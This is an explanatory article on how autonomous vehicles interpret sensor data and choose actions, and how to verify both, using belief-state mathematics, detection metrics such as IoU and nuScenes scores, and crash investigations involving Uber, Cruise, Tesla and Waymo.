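# Whether an AI system reads its sensors correctly and chooses well, and how to check both before deployment

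## What does it mean for an AI system to interpret the world correctly?

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, survey drone or underwater robot, works out for itself how to achieve a goal that people give it. Its software uses numbers from its sensors to build a description of what is nearby and how it is moving, then chooses an action based on that description. A collision can result from a wrong description, even if the software chose faultlessly based on it, or from a bad choice based on a correct one. So before the system first works among people, somebody has to judge both whether the description matches the world and whether the chosen actions are the best available.

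For a robot arm in a car factory, this is more or less ordinary product testing, because the factory controls what the arm can meet and engineers can predict everything it will do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls such a machine automated. It reserves "autonomous" for systems that make their own decisions in surroundings nobody controls, where, according to the paper, situations vary too much to test every one. The difficulty has little to do with intelligence, since a very simple robot in a busy street is harder to check than a clever one in a cage.

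### From the camera to the brake

A car is travelling at 50 km/h while a pedestrian walks towards the road. The car's camera chip turns light from the street into an array of a few million brightness values, called the observation. The pedestrian's presence slightly changes these values, but nothing in the array identifies a pedestrian. Perception is the part of the software that turns raw sensor data into estimates of what is where. It is typically a neural network that draws a box around a patch of the image, labels it "pedestrian" and attaches a score.

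The estimates go into the world model, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and how they change. (The term is also used for simulators that generate video for testing.) For example, the world model might place a person three metres to the side of the car's path, approaching it at 1.5 metres per second. The software uses this entry and a rule about how people walk to predict that the person will be in the car's path in two seconds, during which the car will travel about 28 metres. The policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action from what it "believes" (the field's word for what the machine has stored), then produces a command to brake. Once the car slows, its camera takes the next image from a different spot than it would have otherwise. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it observes next.

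Leahy and colleagues use nearly the same example, a requirement to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. This requirement covers how the system perceives a pedestrian in a sensor signal, what it decides to do, and how it carries out the decision. Engineers describe each of these in different terms (pixels and boxes, distances and priorities, brake pressure), and a proof or test in one set of terms does not automatically apply in another. Checking is even harder for some newer driving systems, which use a single network trained to turn camera input into steering. Any world model they have is somewhere in the network's internal numbers, and engineers cannot read it directly.

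An AI system's picture of the world can be correct without being complete. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down if people want to cross, however many there are and whatever colour their shirts are, so misjudging shirt colour is not a mistake for this purpose. If the car is also supposed to save time, the number of people matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. What the picture must contain therefore depends on the system's goals. Rakow calls a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs relevant if the designer cannot drop any part of it without making the system less successful.

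### The belief state

In *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) have the machine store a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given all observations so far. They found that storing only the best guess, the simplest option, is insufficient in general, because a good action often depends on how uncertain that guess is. A lost robot, for example, may do best to look for a landmark first, but it can't tell from a best guess alone that it is lost. In their design, a state estimator keeps the belief state up to date, and a policy maps the belief state to an action.

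The estimator works by a fixed rule. Write b(s) for the old belief that the world is in state s, a for the last action and o for the new observation. The new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ N

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′, so the sum over all old states s is the system's predicted belief in s′ before the new observation. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of getting observation o if the world is in s′. N makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The new belief in a state is therefore proportional to the probability of the observation in that state times the belief predicted from the last step.

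Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three other squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the belief becomes 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the figures are 10%, 16% and 74%. Two moves without seeing the goal have raised the belief in the last square from a third to almost three quarters.

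All this depends on the estimator having the correct T and O, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that condition. When it holds, the belief state gives the true probabilities, and a policy that is optimal for the beliefs is also optimal for the world. On a real street, nobody has the correct T and O. The software contains an estimate of how people move and a measurement of how often a detector misses them.

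### Two frames with nothing in them

Suppose that at a certain kind of crossing a pedestrian is in the road on 1% of approaches. The detector finds 95% of the pedestrians who are there, and when nobody is there it raises a false alarm 2% of the time. To keep the sum short, let nobody move between one frame and the next, so that the predicted belief is just the previous one. The detector looks at the first frame and finds nothing. That outcome had a probability of 5% if a pedestrian was there and 98% if not, so the new belief that a pedestrian is there is

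(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. (Had the detector fired, the belief would have risen only to about 32%. Empty roads are so much more common here that false alarms outnumber real finds by two to one.) The second frame also comes back empty. Putting 0.05% through the same calculation gives about 0.003%.

That last step assumed that after missing a pedestrian once, the detector would still have a 95% chance of finding the same pedestrian a moment later. This may not hold if, for example, it missed the pedestrian because of a dark coat against a dark hedge, since both will still be there a tenth of a second later. The second frame then repeats the first frame's error and adds no information, so the estimated probability of a pedestrian should stay at 0.05%. Software that treats the frames as independent will make that estimate about twenty times too low.

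Sensor fusion methods commonly assume that measurement errors are independent of each other once the true state is fixed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) relies on this assumption when it multiplies the probabilities of separate measurements together. If the assumption fails, engineers have to model the measurements jointly or combine them conservatively. There is good reason to expect it to fail. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for virtual testing of vehicles, says these errors depend on the object's position relative to the car, its size and material, whether a truck is blocking the view, and how the scene develops over time. Most of these factors hardly change from one frame to the next, so errors in consecutive frames are likely to be correlated.

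One solution is to treat whether a new observation repeats an earlier one as uncertain. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) does this for a robot that looks at objects from several places. The robot assigns a probability that each new view repeats an earlier one, so views from nearly the same spot add little evidence. If the second frame at the crossing has an even chance of being a repeat, the belief is about 0.027%, ten times the figure from assuming the frames are independent. But someone has to supply an accurate probability of a repeat.

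Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can also make a system too uncertain, unlike the overconfident car at the crossing. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) describes a system that keeps a set of possible states large enough to hold 90% of its belief. In a controlled study, a hidden nuisance event corrupted several perceived features at once, but the system treated their errors as unrelated. The set still covered the true state as intended, but it grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. A version that acted on a single best guess failed under the same errors.

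### Four claims in one

"The system understands its surroundings and acts well" is therefore several claims, and each needs its own check:

- The picture matches the world now.
- The system's stated uncertainty is right.
- Its predictions of how the world will change are right.
- Its action is the best one given the picture.

On an approach where the road really was empty, the car's picture was correct, but its estimate of a 0.003% chance that a pedestrian was there was still too low by a factor of twenty. Detecting that error requires a count over many approaches. Out of 100,000 approaches on which the software arrived at 0.003%, there should be a pedestrian in the road on about three, but there will be one on about fifty if the frames were repeating each other's errors. Engineers call agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency calibration, and a system can be accurate nearly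 all the time and still be poorly calibrated.

Prediction is a separate matter because it depends on T, which no one can confirm from a single image. A car can locate a pedestrian to the centimetre, give an accurate margin of error, and still predict that the pedestrian will keep walking when they are about to stop for a phone call.

The last step is choosing an action. Suppose slowing down has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 10,000. If the car's estimated probability of hitting a pedestrian is 0.05%, driving on has an expected loss of 5, so the car should slow down. If the estimate is 0.003%, the expected loss is 0.3, so the car should drive on. The policy is the same in both cases, and it is correct. If the lower estimate is wrong and the car hits someone, an investigator who examines only the policy will find no fault. Similarly, if a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian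 and correctly brakes, a tester who counts only collisions will miss the mistake. Regret, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, is therefore a different measurement from the error in the car's interpretation of the world.

### Ground truth, and where the numbers hold

To check a system's estimates, a tester needs ground truth, which is the best available independent record of the actual state of the world. Rakow's formal model has separate structures for the world as it is and the world as the system represents it. The system chooses its actions from its beliefs alone, and those actions then change the real world. Because the system has no access to the ground truth, even what its designers label "knowledge" is only firm belief. It usually cannot wait for better information either. For example, a moving car has to act even when it has no data on whether the road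 ahead is slippery.

It is easier to establish what was on the street during testing, because people can survey it or label the images by hand. These records have errors of their own, and they cover only the streets and days on which somebody collected them. The detector's 95% detection rate applies to those streets and days. If the true rate at night is 60%, one empty frame should leave the estimated probability of a pedestrian at about 0.4%, but software that still uses 95% will compute 0.05%.

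For this reason, developers of driving systems state an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which the system is meant to work. Leahy and colleagues find this useful for roads, which are fairly orderly, and want something similar for less orderly places such as homes. They also see a gap in it. A system may leave its stated conditions, or it may be inside them while its model of them is wrong. In their view, deployment needs methods that can tell these situations apart, which existing monitors are not designed to do.

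### Meeting the requirements, and having the right ones

Engineers divide the checking into verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks whether the requirements are the right ones. If a car is required to stop ten feet from any pedestrian, verification establishes whether it does, and validation establishes whether ten feet is enough when the pedestrian is a four-year-old with a ball. Usage varies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), for instance, uses "validation" only for checking whether the model behind a proof still fits once the system moves to a new environment. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that the terms still needed some work for AI.

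The distinction matters for perception, where a system can pass verification against a badly chosen number. "The detector shall find 95% of pedestrians in each frame" is easy to state and test, but danger tends to come from runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracking software drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the car in all nine frames of a given stretch would be about two in a trillion. If the misses share a cause, the per-frame figure is almost useless for estimating how often such a run occurs. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found the same pattern in simulated car-following. More frequent detection prevented more collisions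 only up to a rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. A developer could therefore raise the detection rate from 95% to 97% and satisfy a stricter requirement without making the car any safer.

### Who posed the problem

The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group first met in April 2014 at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The participants had hoped to find mathematics that would make the number of states they needed to check manageable, but they left with a list of open research problems. One of their examples was a robot that fetches a gallon of milk from the store. Its instructions don't cover crossing streets or running people over, but a verifier has to worry about both. The group asked whether anyone could verify that the robot has enough information to make a decision, how to tell a wrong specification from a wrong model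 of the environment when something fails, and how much evidence is enough. Testers of ordinary software give special attention to corner cases, which are rare combinations of extreme conditions, but the group regarded an autonomous system as "one massive corner case". The group had also noticed that someone wary of a robot will wander about in front of it after watching it behave for a few minutes.

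The report of that meeting lists about fourteen challenges. In *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, a set of slides from about five years later, Redfield says that 26 were identified in 2014 and that new ones were appearing faster than old ones were being solved. Several concern the choice of action, including how to define the "optimal" solution to verify against and how to show that a given solution is optimal. Redfield, a founding co-chair of the robotics committee that grew up around the subject, also reduces verification to three questions, using the example of a robot and a cup: whether the robot is physically able to lift a cup, which cup it chooses, and whether lifting a cup was the right thing to do in the situation. The last is the hardest for autonomous systems, because often nobody has worked out beforehand what the right thing would be.

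Progress since has been slow. In *Verification of autonomous systems*, Redfield, Olszewska and colleagues say that verification is a bottleneck in getting autonomous systems out of the laboratory because nobody can explain why they fail. An IEEE guide to verification was nearly finished in June 2026, after six years of drafting. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, say that it covers open challenges as well as recommended practices.

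Leahy and colleagues write in *Open-world verification* (2024 version; accepted by the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in January 2026) that most autonomous systems will need to keep their own abstraction of the environment, and that "it is not clear how to verify that such an abstraction is correct". They add that how the abstraction affects the system's decisions is not well understood either. In the worst case, the designer and the system both have only a minimal representation of the environment, and one would still hope for the "correct" decision. They put the word in quotation marks because defining what it means in such a case is itself an open problem.

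## How do wrong interpretations arise, and why does the system not notice?

Driving software records its estimates, so after a crash investigators can compare them with what was on the road. Four cases from 2018 to 2026 involved different failures. An Uber test car could not represent a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. A Cruise robotaxi registered a frontal collision as a side impact. Tesla's driver assistance kept running when its cameras could no longer see well enough. A Waymo robotaxi was following a police officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer.

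### A person pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the software's data moment by moment.

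Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. From then on the labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software followed her until the collision, but its label for her and its prediction of her path kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
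| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of driving along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the new label lasted a little longer, the software used the label's goal and predicted travel along the lane next to the car's own. Both predictions were wrong because the woman was walking across the road.

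The right label might not have been enough either. The software gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from their measured speed, and only if it kept detecting them as pedestrians. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This omission and the loss of her earlier positions when her label changed made each other worse. If the software had kept those positions, a few would have been enough to establish that she was moving sideways, whatever her label.

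The software planned to steer around the woman to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because the company worried about violent braking for false alarms. After that second, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard just to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Volvo's own emergency braking was always off when Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

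Uber limited ordinary braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction within the first three and a half seconds after detection would have let the car stop without emergency braking.

The NTSB listed the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator was supposed to guard against this kind of software error, and an attentive one would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

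Testing the software on jaywalkers was an obvious way to look for the fault. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and Uber trained its operators for them on a closed course with motorised dummies. Running the software past the same dummies, and comparing each predicted path with where the dummy was two seconds later, could have exposed the problem, as could replaying recordings of the jaywalkers the cars had already met. Uber's crash statistics were much less useful. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software in control, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

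After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault in this case, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other cases, such as a person pushing a shopping trolley, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

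### A collision recorded on the wrong side of the car

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Up to this point the software had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision between them, but the planning software checked such paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route.

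The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a braking command a quarter of a second before impact because it had detected that the space ahead was occupied, though it had no steady record of a person there. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h and one of its front wheels ran over her.

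The software had to establish which side of the car had been hit, because the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It used the object's tracked position from just before the impact. The woman was by then so close to the front bumper that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracked position therefore put her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and set off again 0.05 seconds later, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

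A more accurate label would not have changed the pull-over. Exponent points out that after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it was already responding as if it had hit a person, but it had the wrong position for that person.

Investigators disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car might still have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses this figure to argue that the software was too slow. Taken alone, that is a harsh standard, because it leaves no time to recognise someone who has just fallen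 into the road. Koopman's other argument seems stronger. The Nissan had hit her in view of the robotaxi's cameras more than two seconds before the 0.78-second mark, and the software did not treat this as a reason to slow down.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the car's behavior as consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. A person whom a car has just hit a few feet away is still there when the tracker loses them. Something similar happened after the second collision. The woman's legs were visible throughout to a camera on the left side of the car, and the software briefly detected them but never labelled or tracked them. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues for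 more cautious operation and suggests that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging entirely.

According to Koopman, Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But a tester could have checked for the first error without foreseeing the Nissan, by placing a dummy against each part of the front bumper, where the car's own body blocks the lidar's view, and comparing the recorded side of impact with the true one. Repeating the test with a lane edge misplaced on the map would have covered the second error. Koopman regards mapping errors as inevitable, so the software has to cope with them. Cruise accepted the findings, changed the software and filed a recall in November 2023.

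### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Because glare or fog can blind a camera, Tesla also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

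The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began investigating this software in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

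A blinded camera is an extreme case of the night-time detector in the previous section, whose software went on assuming its daytime detection rate. In heavy glare an empty frame means almost nothing, but unless something tells the software that the camera is failing, it will treat a road it can't see as an empty one. (FSD does not necessarily calculate probabilities in that way, but any system that reads a lack of detections as a clear road has the same problem.)

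Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so the other six would probably have happened much as they did. Nine crashes among roughly 2.4 million vehicles do not give a crash rate. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency thinks could have led to under-reporting.

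In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website also tells drivers that they must actively supervise the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, quotes these statements and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA had already upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis when it sent the letter, and Tesla's reply was due on 12 August.

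The letter nearly specifies the test the system needed before release. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise an obscured view and then alert the driver. Both matter because the warning has to come while the driver can still act on it. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 124 metres to stop. An alert that comes only when the cameras can see no further than 60 metres is too late for a stationary car at that distance, even though the system has recognised the obscured view. Engineers could measure these distances and delays on a closed road with artificial fog, a low sun and a dummy vehicle.

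### The officer behind an obstruction

On 19 November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over people directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

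Together these accounts suggest that the car was waiting at the officer's signal, lost sight of the officer, and moved off. If so, the software failed to retain a fact after the evidence for it went out of view. Seeing no officer on an open stretch of road is good reason to think that the officer has left. But when a lorry blocks the view, the camera will see no officer whether or not one is there, so the software should not change its estimate of whether the officer is present. It has to distinguish an empty road from a blocked view. It also has to represent the order separately from the officer, because an instruction to stop still applies when the officer steps behind a lorry.

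NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another Waymo recall, in which cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights.

This situation would be easy to stage. An actor in uniform signals the car to stop, someone drives a van between them, and the car should not move. Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. If the car waits as long as it can't see the officer, it may still be waiting after the officer has left, so someone has to specify when an order expires. A useful test would vary how long the van stays there and whether the officer is still present when it leaves.

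Waymo completed its software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the company called both filings standard steps in validating and refining its technology.

### Why the system's confidence gave no warning

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on the crash trip, and Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the Cruise accident. Koopman calls the problem at Cruise a functional insufficiency, which means that a system works as its engineers designed it but the design is inadequate. A self-check that looks for dead cameras and late messages will not detect an inadequate design.

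A classifier typically scores an image against a fixed list of labels, so a high confidence score for "bicycle" means that "bicycle" fits better than the other labels on the list. The score does not measure whether the list includes the right label, or how confident the system is about what the object will do next. Uber's software could have classified the woman as a pedestrian with 99% confidence and still have had no goal of crossing the road to assign to her.

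Uber's software changed its label for the woman at least seven times in under five seconds, which was itself a sign that something was wrong. A belief state, as Kaelbling and colleagues describe it, would have divided the probability among several labels and kept the record of her movement under all of them. Uber's software acted on one label at a time and discarded much of the evidence that the labels disagreed. Researchers have better methods for measuring uncertainty, but no method can use discarded information.

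Checking confidence against results before deployment may not reveal overconfidence in dangerous conditions if those conditions are rare. Suppose a detector reports 99% confidence on each of a million frames. In ordinary light it is right 99% of the time, but on a hundred frames with severe glare it is right only half the time. Over the whole million it is right 98.995% of the time, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. To find the problem, a tester would have to know that glare matters and score those frames separately.

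Even a system that registers danger may not act on it promptly, because responding to false alarms can also do harm. At the crossing in the previous section, two out of three alarms were false even with a good detector. Braking hard for each one would be dangerous, and drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong. Uber introduced the one-second delay because of concerns about false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards.

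A sensor that does not share the main sensors' blind spot can help. In Teslas that no longer use radar, the degradation detector has to assess the cameras' view without that check. In the Cruise crash, a signal from the wheels stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the left rear wheel was turning differently from the other three. The software still had no record of a person under the car, but it registered a loss of driving ability and brought the car to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

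## What can the system's picture be compared with, and which errors matter?

Crash investigators can compare a car's estimates with what was on the street because they know who was hit and where. To find the same errors before release, a developer needs a reliable record of what was on thousands of ordinary streets where no crash happened. The developer also has to decide which disagreements with that record matter, because even a good detector produces thousands of them.

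### Where ground truth comes from

Most ground truth comes from people who draw boxes on recordings. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public dataset of 1,000 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Annotators put a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, pedestrian, traffic cone and so on at half-second intervals in the recordings.

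Human annotators miss objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a second round of labelling for several well-known driving datasets, which found missing, misplaced and misclassified objects. In every dataset, the new labels left out fewer visible objects than the originals. KITTI, an older dataset from Karlsruhe, did especially badly, partly because the check also counted objects in regions its makers had marked "don't care". If a detector finds a pedestrian the annotator missed, the scoring software counts the detection as a false alarm.

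Practitioners quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) blame annotation errors on tired annotators, unstable tools and vague rules about partly hidden objects. One warned against drawing boxes too small, because a car that underestimates an obstacle's size may pass too close to it.

Some labelling errors come from the way the sensor works. A lidar sweeps its laser around the scene, so it does not measure everything at the same instant. If a sweep takes a tenth of a second, a car at 90 km/h moves 2.5 metres in that time, and an annotator who treats the sweep as a snapshot may put the car's box in the wrong place. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in the datasets it examined, two of them public. Fast-moving objects were worst affected.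 The errors changed benchmark results by more than a new method typically improves on the previous best. When two detectors score a point apart, label errors may therefore explain the difference.

The same work corrects the boxes offline by requiring each object to follow a physically possible path that agrees with the sensor data. Annotators working after the drive can also use later frames, which the car doesn't have while driving. If a few ambiguous pixels turn out two seconds later to have been a cyclist, the annotator can go back and label them. But later frames from the same camera don't help with something that camera never saw, and a method that smooths paths could remove a real swerve.

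Sensors elsewhere can fill some of those gaps. At an intersection near Munich, roadside cameras and a lidar record the same traffic as a test car. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that a detector with access to the roadside data did considerably better on objects relevant to the car. The detector also tended to place those objects slightly too far from the car, so anyone using a second viewpoint as ground truth has to check that the two sets of sensors agree on position. On a closed track, engineers can fit a dummy with a positioning device and know where it is to within centimetres, but they can test only the situations they thought to stage.

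A simulator provides exact object positions automatically, without labelling errors. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, logged the true bounding box of every object while their software drove in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The weakness is that the detector's input is artificial too.

### Hidden people and intentions

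The nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point had landed on it. Liao and colleagues exclude objects that are completely hidden from the car's camera when they score detection from the car's viewpoint. These rules suit a detector, which can't find a child whom no sensor has registered, but they are wrong for a world model. A tracker loses no points for dropping a pedestrian as soon as she walks behind a van, and if it correctly keeps tracking her, it may be marked down for a false alarm because no label matches its box. The robotaxi that apparently lost track of a police officer behind an obstruction could have scored well under these rules.

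Testing the system's memory requires knowing where the person was while she was hidden, which a roadside camera or a simulator can show. If she comes out on the other side of the van, annotators can also fill in the gap, but they are guessing that she kept walking.

Intentions are harder to check because no sensor records them. An annotator can note that a pedestrian is standing, but not that she is about to cross. Testers usually rely on what she did next, though she might have done something else. If the software gave a 70% chance of crossing and she stayed on the kerb, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, so a tester has to check calibration over many forecasts, meaning whether pedestrians given a 70% chance of crossing do cross about 70% of the time. Even then, the recording shows how people behaved around the car that made it, and they might have behaved differently around a car that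 slowed down earlier.

### The standard scores

To score a detector, software first has to decide which of its boxes match which real objects. A common measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Suppose a detector places a box half a metre too far forward. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the detected and true boxes overlap on 7.2 of the 9.0 square metres they cover together, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.8. For a pedestrian with a box 0.6 metres square, the same error gives an IoU of about 0.09. KITTI requires 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian, so the car counts as detected and the pedestrian as missed. Caesar and colleagues avoid this dependence on object size by matching boxes on the distance between their centres.

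A detector gives each box a confidence score, and a developer chooses a cut-off below which the software ignores boxes. At any cut-off,

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes reported

recall = real objects found ÷ all real objects

Lowering the cut-off generally finds more objects at the price of more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it covers all cut-offs at once. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues calculate it with matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then average over these distances and ten classes of object to get the mean average precision (mAP). The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines this with the quality of the matched boxes:

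NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))] ÷ 10

The sum runs over five average errors e: position in metres, size as a fraction, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes (such as sitting or standing) as a fraction. The best detector in the 2019 nuScenes competition had an mAP of 0.528 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.14, which gives (2.64 + 3.68) ÷ 10, or about 0.63. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses the formula.

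The formula treats errors of one metre, one radian and one metre per second as equally bad, which is convenient but arbitrary. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, ask how a speed error of 5 metres per second compares with a box that is 25% too large. The formula also caps each error at 1, so all errors above that score the same. One camera-based detector in the competition had an average speed error of 1.55 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and got no points for speed, just as it would have with an error of 10 metres per second.

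### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a test street has ten cars and ten pedestrians. Detector A misses a car parked 50 metres away in the next lane. Detector B misses a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead in the test vehicle's own lane. Both detect everything else with equally accurate boxes and no false alarms. A has an average precision of 0.9 for cars and 1 for pedestrians, and B has the reverse. Both have an mAP of 0.95 and the same NDS.

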